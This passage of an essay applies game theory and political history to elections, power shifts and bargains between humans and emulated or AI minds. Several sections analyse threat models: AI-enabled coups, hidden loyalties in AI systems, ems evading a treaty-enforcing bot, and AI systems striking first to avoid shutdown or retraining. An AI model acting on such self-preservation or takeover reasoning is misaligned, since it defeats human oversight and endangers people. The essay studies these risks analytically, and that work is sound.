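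Ems would find some of this easier than humans do. Copies made from one em last week can probably predict one another's decisions, so a clan may not need an election to coordinate its members. But different clans would still need a common signal, which a host could deny them. If every em gets its news through its host, the host can show each a different result, or show all of them a false landslide. It could also restore everyone to the day before the vote, as Karnofsky imagines. So Fearon's mechanism requires a source of information that the host can't alter, and enough ems able to act on it. If the host can halt all of them at once, they may know that it stole the election and be unable to respond.

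Distrust can have the same effect as fraud. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* (2023) describes how it spread in the United States. If one party tries to overturn a result, the other may conclude that it will never win again if its opponents regain power, and become less willing to follow the rules itself. That confirms the first party's suspicions. In the compliance condition, $p$ is what the losers believe about later elections, so it can fall even if nobody has cheated. A false rumour that a rival clan had made ten thousand secret copies could lower $p$ enough for the losers to fight.

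### Income and the survival of democracies

The best-known evidence about when losers comply concerns national income. In a democracy, Przeworski reports, the chance of survival rises steeply with income per person:

| Annual income per person (1985 dollars) | Expected life of a democracy |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | about 8 years |
| $1,001 to $2,000 | 18 years |
| Above $6,000 | no end in sight |

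When he wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income per person was $6,055, adjusted for price differences between countries. This may be because people in a rich country have more to lose from a war, which makes $c$ in the compliance condition higher.

Later events have weakened the finding. The Thai army overthrew civilian governments in 2006 and 2014, and by 2014 Thais were on average richer than Argentines had been in 1976. In 2020 Sweden's V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, announced that Hungary was no longer a democracy, although there had been no coup and its income per person was well above Przeworski's threshold. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared also questioned whether income was the cause. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), they found that the link between income and democracy disappears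 when one compares each country only with itself at other times. Some older feature of a country's history may have made it both rich and democratic.

Przeworski's statistic is hard to apply to ems. Imagine a country of 10 million humans with an average income of $60,000 and 990 million ems earning $500 each, just enough to run their hardware. Income per person is about $1,100, so on Przeworski's figures its democracy should last eighteen years, or 18,000 subjective years for ems running at 1,000 times human speed. But the country's total income is over a trillion dollars, and its poor are not hungry. No country in the human record resembles this one, so the prediction deserves little confidence.

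An em on a subsistence wage would lose little in a fight. It has no savings or house, and if a friend keeps an archived copy of it, it may not lose its life either, so $c$ is low. If it has some chance of winning a fight, it has little reason to accept defeat in an election unless it can expect to win office fairly often. Most ems on these wages would have almost no chance of winning, because fighting takes hardware they can't afford. They would comply out of weakness, and could become dangerous if somebody gave them weapons or access to servers.

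Poverty may also affect elections more directly. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* cites John Stuart Mill's view that high wages and universal reading are the two elements of democracy. Ems could all read, but an em that has to work every subjective hour to pay its rent would have no time to follow or run a campaign.

### Soldiers and voters

If votes work partly as a count of fighters, people should tend to get the vote when rulers need them to fight. Similarly, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality tends to shrink as a larger share of the population serves in the army. Some reforms fit this pattern well. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for universal male suffrage used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to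 19 for those who had served in the war, and took the vote from conscientious objectors for five years.

But the same British law gave the vote to millions of women over 30, few of whom had fought. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a war to prompt it. Prussia conscripted its men, but from 1849 to 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid, and it gave up that system only after losing a war. Mass military service seems to have strengthened the case for the vote without being necessary or sufficient.

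Military technology may have opened this opportunity and later closed it. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) attributes the growth of very large armies to railways, which could move and supply them, and their decline to more accurate weapons, which made large concentrations of troops less useful. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France suspended conscription around 2000, yet neither country took the vote from anyone. This is somewhat reassuring, but both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

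Rulers may also extend the vote to avoid a revolution, as Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Suppose the poor can revolt only occasionally, such as in a recession or after a lost war. The rich could promise to tax themselves and share the money, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because they can then set the tax rate themselves after the crisis. The rich accept this because they would lose more in a revolution.

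The British prime minister Earl Grey said the principle of the Reform Act of 1832 was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found statistical evidence that supports him in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They studied the Swing riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830 and 1831, and found that English constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that a wider electorate makes it harder for politicians to win by handing favours to a few, so much of the elite may have wanted reform in order to get clean water and paved streets. Fearon objects that the threat of revolt explains why policy would follow the wishes of the poor but not why anyone would need elections, since a dictator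 with the median income would choose the same tax rate as the voters would.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory makes the surprising prediction that groups who can always revolt may get less voting power than groups who can revolt only occasionally. A permanent threat makes rulers' promises of future payments believable, so rulers have less need to give up power. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), by Paul Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger, reports a similar pattern. When the Russian government created local assemblies in 1864, it gave peasants less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often.

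If ems resemble those peasants, they might win the vote during a brief advantage, such as a month when only they understand a new power grid. An em workforce that could shut down the grid at any time might get better pay but not the vote. If it could never shut down the grid, it would have no such leverage and would have to rely on arguments about justice.

### Rulers who no longer need citizens

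*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that AI would remove the leverage that citizens have had over governments. It observes that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff the ministries and fill the army, and a government that treats its citizens too badly loses some of that help. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens and lose nothing. Nobody would have to plan this. Each office would replace people with cheaper machines for ordinary reasons, and people would lose the influence they had through their work.

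Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always required cooperation from many people, and it can fail if soldiers won't fire or officials won't carry out orders. A leader who could replace them with AI would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues warn about AI systems openly built to be loyal to one person, loyalties that a developer hides in systems sold to the state, and a few people having sole access to AI that can plan strategy or break into computers.

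If a ruler's AI army makes victory nearly certain and losses from fighting nearly zero, then $q$ is close to 1 and $c$ is close to 0. Under the winners' condition, $q \le p + (1-d)c$, the ruler then holds elections only if $p$, the ruler's chance of winning them, is also close to 1. The citizens have almost no chance in a fight, so they comply however small their chance of winning an election.

Ems could produce the same result without any other kind of AI. In a human army of ten thousand, a ruler can't know how many will refuse to shoot at a crowd, and a few refusals may spread. A ruler with ten thousand copies of one soldier can test that soldier in a simulation first and, if she refuses, look for somebody else to copy.

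One reply to these arguments is that rulers have to worry about one another as well as citizens. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) models elections as a way for elites to share power even when ordinary people can't revolt, and notes that countries leaving autocracy tend to hold competitive elections before they allow wide participation or limit the executive. So a country whose citizens were powerless might still hold elections if several groups controlled separate AI armies. But those groups could reach the same settlement by voting only among themselves. This reply is therefore a much stronger reason to expect elections to continue than to expect a human shopkeeper or an em tenant to have a vote in them.

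Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and that governments could insist on this before buying them. A machine that reliably refused would protect democracy better than a conscript who might be frightened or bribed. This protection depends on whether outsiders can check what a system would do, since a hidden loyalty might not show until the day of the coup. Making an em refuse reliably would mean editing its mind or choosing whom to copy, and a ruler could use the same methods to make it obey.

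Oil states provide some indirect evidence, because a government that lives on oil revenue also has less need of its citizens' work and taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing resource wealth to make them more autocratic. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it stayed one. This may mean that habits and institutions can survive after a government stops needing its people's money, but Norway still needed its people's work, including on the oil rigs.

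Citizens might keep some leverage over a government by owning the data centres. If every household held a share, the government would depend on households for computing power much as it once depended on them for labour. But a worker can withhold her labour by staying at home, while a shareholder needs a court to enforce her claim, and the government may control the court.

Ems, by contrast, might be the workers and soldiers the state comes to depend on. If they could refuse to work and the state could not replace them with older archived copies, they would have the kind of leverage that conscripts and factory workers had a century ago, and humans would have lost it to them.

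## What happens to an agreement when power shifts

Humans who foresee ems gaining leverage over them could halt the ems and destroy the archives while humans still control most of the hardware. They might do this even if sharing the hardware would leave both sides better off.

Fighting is destructive, so there should usually be some division that both sides prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fight anyway. The first is that each side hides its real strength in the hope of a better deal, and the other miscalculates. The second is the commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain. The declining party may then attack while it can still win, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

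Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and what it would allow Russia to do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for peace, but everyone knew that once Russia was stronger, Austria would have to accept a more aggressive policy. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a state that expects a rival to develop superintelligence first.

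Better information would not remove the problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that if ignorance were the only cause of war, a government that knew exactly what its opponent would settle for would always concede that much. Yet Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it became more certain of what he wanted. A host that could read every em's memory might confirm that the ems would ask for more once they could get it.

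### How large a decline leads to war

Imagine that humans and ems share a resource worth 1 in every period. A war would destroy 20% of it permanently, and the winner would keep the rest forever. Each side values the next period at $d = 0.9$ of the present one, and humans would win a war today with a probability of 80%. (These figures, and the others in the examples below, are illustrative.) For humans, fighting now is worth

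$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.9} = 6.4$$

where the first 0.8 is their chance of winning and the second is what the war leaves.

If humans wait, the most the ems can offer them this period is the whole resource, which is worth 1. From the next period on, humans would win a war with probability $p'$. Fearon assumes that the rising side then makes all the demands and leaves the other just enough to keep it from fighting, which here is $0.8p'$ per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

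$$1 + \frac{0.9 \times 0.8\,p'}{1 - 0.9} = 1 + 7.2\,p'$$

This is less than 6.4 whenever $p'$ is below 0.75. So humans fight now if their chance of winning will drop below 75% next period, even if the ems offer them everything in the meantime.

If strength is proportional to numbers and ems are a fifth of the population, there are 20 ems for every 80 humans. Once the ems double to 40, the humans' chance of winning a war falls from 80% to 67%, so humans attack before the doubling. Both sides would do better with a permanent 70–30 split. Humans would get 7 instead of the 6.4 they expect from war, and ems would get 3 instead of 1.6. But the ems can't credibly promise to keep to that split, because after the doubling they could raise their share to almost 47% before humans found it worthwhile to fight.

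The 75% figure depends heavily on who gets the 0.2 per period that peace saves. In Powell's version of the model, the declining side makes the later offers and keeps all of it.

| Who gets what peace saves in later periods | Humans fight if their chance will fall below | Growth in em numbers that humans will tolerate in one period |
|---|---|---|
| Ems get all of it | 75% | 1.33 times |
| Each side gets half | 62.5% | 2.4 times |
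| Humans get all of it | 50% | 4 times |

A single doubling therefore leads to war only if humans expect to get less than a third of the savings. That seems quite possible if the ems will be negotiating from growing strength, but it is far from certain.

Powell's more general result says when no offer at all can keep the peace. Let $W_h(t)$ and $W_e(t)$ be what humans and ems could each secure by fighting at time $t$, and let $B$ be the value of the resource over all periods, here 10. War follows if

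$$d\,W_e(t+1) - W_e(t) \;>\; B - W_h(t) - W_e(t)$$

The left side measures how much stronger the ems become in one period, and the right side is the total that peace saves. With one doubling per period, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 2. With two doublings the two sides are equal, and with three the left side is 3.2. If ems double every month and the parties can renegotiate only once a quarter, humans will fight under every assumption in the table. If the parties could renegotiate every month instead, they might avoid war, at least for the first month.

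The result also depends on the other assumptions. If war destroyed half the resource instead of a fifth, one doubling would not make humans fight, even in the first row. The example also treats a 20% chance of losing everything as an ordinary cost, whereas people facing extinction might refuse the gamble. And strength may not follow numbers. If humans can switch off the ems' servers, the dangerous moment is when ems acquire their own hardware.

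Fearon assumes that no third party can enforce a bargain. Inside a country, courts and police normally do this, but a constitution has to bind whoever controls them. (Whether AI systems could be the enforcers is a question of institutional design.) Fearon notes that humans have a commitment problem too, because they cannot bind themselves to fight next period rather than accept larger demands. If they could, their bargaining position would not get worse and they would have no reason to fight now.

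The rising side can also limit its own strength. In the balance-of-power politics of old Europe, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. Ems might accept a limit on copying for the same reason. In the first row of the table, the limit would have to hold their growth to a third per period, and they would have to give humans the entire resource while growing that fast. A licensing law would then protect ems from attack as well as other voters from being swamped.

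### Concessions that change the balance

A bargain can also shift power itself. In 1939, Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to may have contributed to the war that followed. Among ems, handing over a server or a password might have the same effect, since whoever receives it can ask for the next one from a stronger position.

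Later work by Fearon, which Powell describes, shows that a long series of such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly. When war destroys a fifth of the resource, fighting is certain under Powell's condition only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. Handing over data centres one at a time would probably stay below this threshold, but handing over the control room of the power grid might not.

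Majority voting also produces jumps, as when a few extra copies gave the largest clan complete control of parliament. Requiring two-thirds of the votes for important decisions would mean that a clan needed more copies before the jump occurred, but the jump would be just as large. A gradual shift in power may therefore be harder to combine with elections than with a division of hardware, which the parties can adjust one machine at a time.

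A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose humans win 80% of the time if they attack first, by cutting the power before the ems can react, but only 40% of the time if the ems attack first, by getting into the control software. To give up a surprise attack, humans need at least $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ of the resource, and the ems need $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. These shares add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole resource. Fearon thinks real advantages are rarely so extreme and more often make other causes of war worse. Separate power supplies and archives in several countries would make a surprise attack on ems less useful, so even humans who distrust ems might benefit from them.

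Powell adds a case in which the problem is a conflict of interest within one side. Suppose a human government takes 80% of whatever humans get while it is in office and 20% after it loses office. In peacetime it has a 30% chance of staying in power, but a victorious war would raise this to 90%. Even if the ems offered humans the entire resource, this government could expect only 38% of it. War would give it an expected 47%, after allowing for the chance of defeat and the damage. It would choose war, although humans as a whole would do better to accept the offer. So a constitution that makes peace better for humans as a whole may still fail, because no single body decides for them with all their interests in mind.

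### Refusing a reform because of the next one

A group in power may also reject a change that would benefit it. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in the opening example of *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). An elite rules an absolute monarchy and would prefer a constitutional one, because a secure middle class would invest more. But under a constitutional monarchy the middle class would be strong enough to bring in democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite is patient enough, it keeps the absolute monarchy, and both groups are poorer than they could be.

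Their general rule for patient groups is that an arrangement is stable unless a group with the power to change it prefers some other arrangement that is itself stable. People consider where the next constitution would lead as well as whether they would like it.

Consider three constitutions for a country of humans and ems.

| Constitution | Humans get per period | Ems get per period | Who can change it |
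|---|---|---|---|
| Ems have no rights | 5 | 1 | Humans |
| Ems can own property and refuse work | 7 | 4 | Ems |
| Ems also have the vote | 3 | 6 | Ems |

Humans gain from the second constitution because ems work better when they can own things. But if humans adopt it, the ems move to the third constitution in the next period. With $d = 0.9$, keeping ems without rights is worth 50 to humans, while the reform is worth only 34 (one period at 7, then 3 forever). So humans refuse the reform, although both sides prefer the second constitution to the first.

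Humans would accept the reform if the second constitution were guaranteed to last seven periods before ems could vote, because the reform would then be worth slightly more than 50 to them. The ems would give up less under this temporary guarantee than under a permanent one. But ems strong enough to demand the vote are presumably strong enough to demand it early, so the guarantee has the same commitment problem unless something else holds them to it.

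Acemoglu and colleagues' rule also implies, more hopefully, that the threat of a bad outcome two steps away can make the first step safe. Suppose that giving ems the vote would soon let the largest clan copy its way to sole rule, which the smaller clans would hate. If the smaller clans can block any change to the second constitution, which gives ems the vote, they will do so, and humans can adopt it without fear of ending up under one clan's rule.

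All this assumes that people foresee the later reforms, agree about them and care about the distant future. Reformers often misjudge what will follow. Lord John Russell, who helped to draft Britain's Reform Act of 1832, was nicknamed "Finality Jack" for insisting that it settled the question of electoral reform, but he later introduced further reform bills himself. British landowners who predicted that the Act would lead to wider voting rights were right, but they kept much of their wealth for decades after 1832. People who oppose a first right for ems because they expect more to follow may likewise be right about that but overestimate how much they will lose.

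### Granting rights while power is shifting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that giving rights to digital minds could make a takeover easier, because AI systems would start with more power. The same rights could also reduce their motive for a takeover, because they could pursue their goals openly and would have more to lose.

The example of the shared resource can show when each effect is larger. If ems have a chance $q$ of winning a rebellion that destroys a fifth of the resource, they prefer peace as long as their peacetime share $x$ satisfies

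$$x \ge 0.8\,q$$

At first the ems have a share of 0.05 and a 10% chance of winning a rebellion. They rebel because their expected share from doing so is 0.08. Humans could instead grant them wages, holidays and protection from deletion. This would raise their share to 0.25, but it would also let them organise, raising their chance of winning to 30%. They would then need 0.24 to stay peaceful, so 0.25 would be enough. If the grant also included ownership of the servers and raised their chance of winning to 50%, they would need 0.40 and would rebel if their share were still 0.25.

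This suggests starting with rights that improve an em's life a lot and its military position only a little. A right to be restored from an archive after a shutdown probably meets this test, but a right to command the power station does not. However, rights that meet this test leave ems dependent on whoever holds the servers, and such dependence was Kolodny's main complaint. Humans can also withdraw these rights as easily as they granted them, so ems may discount the 0.25 and rebel anyway. Ems' ability to defend a right themselves would make it more believable but also more dangerous.

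MacAskill and Moorhouse also criticise giving every instance a vote. This rule would give digital minds a share of power now and let them increase it later by making more copies of themselves, without asking anyone. Humans deciding whether to adopt it therefore could not know how much power they were giving away.

Humans might give up power without facing any threat. Voters could come to believe that ems are conscious, free them from ownership because slavery is wrong, and let them vote because taxation without representation is wrong too. A few decades later, ems might hold most of the seats in parliament, and they could stop supporting humans without disliking them. If ems are super-beneficiaries in Bostrom and Shulman's sense, the land and energy that keep one human comfortable could give many ems excellent lives. A parliament with ordinary human values might then decline to support humans,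 as a hospital might decline to buy an extremely expensive drug because the money could help more patients elsewhere. Humans would have helped to choose their own replacement through a series of defensible votes, although no voter had approved the whole series.

There are reasons to doubt that it would end this way. Supporting humans may cost a rich em economy almost nothing, and most people don't abandon their grandparents when they find a more efficient use for the money. Ems scanned from humans would probably keep some of this loyalty at first, but later generations might not. People who agree about the facts still disagree about whether replacement would be a loss at all, because some care mainly about how much happiness there is and others about whether humanity continues. A legislature would face a practical difficulty earlier, because voters who fear the last step and can't rule it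 out have a reason to refuse the first, even if they think justice requires it.

### Shares that stay fixed and shares that move

One response to shifting power is to tie each side's share to an agreed measure in the agreement itself. On Buchanan's view, that would amount to renegotiating in advance. Lebanon is an example of what can happen without such a provision.

Lebanon's 1932 census, held under French rule, counted 793,246 people, with six Christians for every five Muslims, according to *Religious Groups In Lebanon*. According to *Debating Lebanon's Power-Sharing*, the unwritten National Pact of 1943 reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian, the office of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim and that of speaker for a Shia Muslim, and gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. The pact did not specify when the next census would be held.

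Lebanon has not held a census since 1932. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* attributes this to fear that the results would strain the political formula. Country Studies, a reference series from the Library of Congress, adds that Maronites in particular feared losing their privileges. The community that expected to lose from a count had enough power to prevent one, so the old figures stayed in force. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) gives a consultancy's estimate that the Christian population has grown by about 175% since 1932 and the Muslim population by about 785%. By those figures, Christians would now be slightly less than a third of the population.

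The original count was political. *Demography and Politics in Lebanon under the Mandate* argues that emigrants, most of them Christians, are a key to understanding how the leaders arrived at the ratios. The political scientist Rania Maktabi, whose research is discussed in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, doubts that the Muslim majority developed mainly after the count. If she is right, the decision about whom to count as Lebanese helped produce the quotas, so they did not simply become outdated. An em register would invite similar manipulation through the decision about whether to count archived ems.

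Lebanon's civil war began in April 1975. Makdisi and Sadaka's *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975–90* recounts that parliament ratified a settlement, the Taif Accord, in October 1989, and that the fighting did not completely end until a year later. The accord gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the quotas contributed to the war. Bou Nassif (2025), in *Lebanon*, thinks a system built on a bargain between Sunnis and Christians failed to accommodate the rapid rise of the Shia. Bahout, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, says more cautiously that the flaws of sect-based government led to the war "in part". Arab Center Washington DC's *Legacies of Lebanon's 1975-1990 Civil War* lists the political system alongside an unbalanced economy, weak state institutions and armed Palestinian factions. MERIP's *Primer* (1990)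 stresses the foreign governments that fought through Lebanese proxies. It also notes that some of the fiercest late battles were fought within the Maronite and Shia communities, which a dispute over Christian and Muslim quotas cannot explain. The quotas look like one serious cause among several, and they made the others harder to address because any reform of the state reopened the question of each sect's share of power.

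Taif replaced one fixed ratio with another, again without tying it to a population count. In 2008, after Hezbollah and its allies had seized parts of Beirut, an agreement at Doha gave the opposition enough cabinet seats to block major decisions. In both cases the shares changed only after fighting.

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, must review its members' quotas, which determine most of their votes, at least every five years. But changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, enough to block a change alone. A member's quota also cannot change without its consent. In December 2010 the governors agreed to shift more than six percentage points of quota towards faster-growing countries such as China. The reform preserved the American veto, but the United States Congress did not approve it until December 2015, so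 it took effect in January 2016. The next review ended in 2020 with no change. The one after that ended in 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by 50%, which adds to the Fund's money but leaves each member's share unchanged.

So a review date by itself achieves little if the old shares remain in place until members agree to change them. No one went to war over IMF quotas, since the stakes were lower and dissatisfied members could turn to other institutions. China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened the same month the 2010 reform took effect. Ems with their own hardware might similarly set up a separate system instead of fighting for a larger share of the old one.

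American reapportionment works better largely because the default is now to reassign seats. During the deadlock of the 1920s, members who expected to lose seats only had to block a new law. Congress ended the deadlock in 1929, before anyone had the 1930 census figures, by passing an act that reassigned seats by formula after later censuses unless Congress decided otherwise. Since then, a state about to lose a seat has had to persuade Congress to stop the change. After the 2020 census, seven states lost one seat each. One of them, New York, gave up a seat it would have kept with 89 more residents.

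Moderate stakes also help an agreement last. A state that loses one of the 435 House seats still has its other seats, its courts and two senators, and it may regain the lost seat in ten years. An automatic formula for ems might move half the seats in a month. It would also need a count that neither the hosts nor the clans could falsify, which would be harder than the Census Bureau's task because ems can copy themselves.

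Even a formula that perfectly adjusts each side's share as power shifts protects only the rising side. The declining side can use the same figures to predict its own loss of power. The southern slave states' share of House seats fell from 46% in the 1790s to 38% in the 1850s. They had long matched the free states in the Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population, but by 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. That year Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without any electoral votes from slave states.

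Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but slaveholders could see that a growing northern majority might one day think differently. In early 1861 Congress tried to make the promise binding by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. The offer did not cover the western territories, where slaveholders also wanted to expand, and it depended on the good faith of the side that was gaining strength. Seven states had already seceded, and the offer brought none of them back.

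## Institutions proposed for humans and digital minds

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI might be able to enforce promises between humans and digital minds like the one that failed to reassure slaveholders in 1861. Other proposals rely less on promises and would give each side something to lose, or let the sides live apart.

### Machines that enforce agreements

Bostrom and Shulman use the term "treaty bot" for an AI system built to enforce a treaty, constitution or law permanently. Its makers could copy it exactly, so that every copy had the same commitments and kept them even if the makers changed their minds. For many agreements it would need at least human-level intelligence, because deciding whether somebody has broken a promise takes judgement.

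It would also need force. In the earlier example of a shared resource, humans and ems both preferred a permanent 70–30 split to war, but the ems could not bind themselves to it. War destroyed a fifth of the resource, so ems with a share of 0.30 will rebel once their chance of winning, $q$, satisfies

$$0.8\,q > 0.30, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 37.5\%$$

If strength is proportional to numbers, humans and treaty bots together must be at least five-thirds as strong as the ems. The example has 80 humans. If there are 80 ems, the bots must supply the strength of another 53 humans. If there are 160 ems, the bots must supply the strength of 187 humans, which makes them stronger than either side.

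Both sides therefore need very good reasons to trust the bots. They could build them together, in a form that each can understand, but this fails if one side can plant a flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side cannot build a good enough bot. An inspector who finds an accidental flaw also has no reason to report it, a weakness that Bostrom and Shulman do not mention. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed could study a human-made bot for 83 subjective years in one calendar month, and then accept it because they had found a flaw that let them evade it.

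Even with a trustworthy enforcer, the parties would still have to decide what to agree on. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will help much more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. They list minority rights, the renunciation of war and tyrannical rule among the things AI enforcers could preserve.

### Command of the forces and inspection of the hardware

To prevent a coup, Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control any AI army or police force. One way would be to give each of $n$ groups a cryptographic key and build the force to obey only orders signed by at least $k$ of them. A coup then needs $k$ groups to conspire, while any $n-k+1$ groups can stop the force from acting by refusing to sign. With five keys and a threshold of three, it takes three groups to do either. Raising the threshold to four makes a coup harder but lets any two groups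 block the force.

Among ems, a thief who copies a keyholder's mind may get the key with it, and five keyholders from one clan may be no safer than one. Timing is the greater difficulty, because joint control depends on several groups being strong enough to insist on it before anyone has a working force of their own.

Bostrom and Shulman also think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private computers. Without some such oversight, an owner could secretly create, imprison or torture someone, and rules such as licences to copy would be unenforceable.

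Bostrom and Shulman would protect privacy with a digital inspector that gets full access to the machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memory of the visit. Its source code could be public so anyone could check how it works. But even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and officials who can choose the questions could ask whether a mind plans to support the opposition. A law would have to fix the list of questions, and someone outside the government would have to check that the inspector was running the published code. Inspection also works only if the state can find the hardware and owners cannot hide its contents. Bostrom and Shulman concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

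### Dividing the resources

Force and inspection protect a settlement without saying who should get what. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide everything between humans and super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more well-being out of resources than humans do:

- (A) Humans get 100%.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

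For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For humans, according to the paper, C may be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the economy so enormous. If each side values its worst outcome at zero, humans should reject C only if they have more than a 90% chance of securing A, and those who want the greatest total well-being should reject it only if they have more than a 99.99% chance of securing B.

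Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, complains that the paper never spells out where the 90% comes from. He supposes that it relies on extra resources mattering less and less to people who are already rich. How quickly they stop mattering makes an extraordinary difference. Suppose human well-being, measured from today's level, rises by the same amount whenever income is multiplied by ten, and the number of humans stays constant. If the economy grows to $G$ times its present size, C is 90% as good as A when

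$$\frac{\log_{10} G - 4}{\log_{10} G} = 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad G = 10^{40}$$

If well-being levels off sooner as income rises, so that it equals $1 - 1/x$ for someone with $x$ times today's income, an economy 100,000 times the present size is enough. Mathers also notes that Bostrom himself once suggested that rich people in such a world might find new and expensive ways to be happy, which would make well-being level off later.

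Bostrom and Shulman say elsewhere that there is a plausible case for giving present-day humanity control of a much larger share, for example 10%, which is a thousand times the human share under C. They consider this case weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone a fantastically good life.

A fixed share for humanity also leaves open how a government should treat individuals. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if fast-copying digital minds have an equal claim to a basic income, the payment will fall below what a human needs to survive. Mathers replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments, since many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair.

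His reply works until the population grows. Suppose a government has a trillion dollars a year for 10 million humans, who need \$10,000 each, and 990 million ems, who need \$500 each (these figures are also invented). Equal payments would give everyone \$1,000, which is too little for the humans to live on. Payments according to need would total \$595 billion. If the number of ems doubled, the total would rise to \$1.09 trillion, more than the government has. Even a fair welfare system would require a limit on copying or a larger budget.

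The three-way comparison is also most persuasive before anyone knows which side will win. A side that has already won can have everything, and Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is to keep it from trampling the other.

### A majority designed to keep the bargain

One of their answers is the plan, mentioned earlier, to create a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans. They compare this to how societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, and their examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

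Apart from the ethics of engineering consent, the scheme has to survive repeated copying and redesign. If each generation loses the protective attitude in 1% of its members, and nothing restores it, the share that still has it after $g$ generations is

$$0.99^g$$

This falls below half after 69 generations, or in less than six years if designers release a new generation every month. Exact copying would slow the drift, but the market would favour newer models. A fast-copying dissenter, like the one among a thousand ems in the earlier example, could end the majority even sooner.

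Exact copies are also easier to attack. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker can experiment on one copy to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it across the entire clan. As a safeguard, they suggest keeping earlier saved states of a mind and letting them veto later changes after seeing the effects. This would catch gradual drift fairly well, provided whoever stores the saved states does not edit them too.

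The scheme assumes that a majority of minds also holds a majority of power. But if a billion digital minds devoted to humanity ran on rented hardware, the owners of that hardware could switch them off after they voted to protect humans.

### Property and contracts before votes

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Unlike some other approaches, this does not require digital minds to care about humans. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary.

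They consider AI systems that want different things from humans, can plan strategically, and are strong enough to fight humanity but not certain to win. Under present law such a system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, so the system has a strong reason to strike first. Either side would try to disable the other permanently, because a half-measure would invite retaliation. Salib and Goldstein give the choices these payoffs:

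| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

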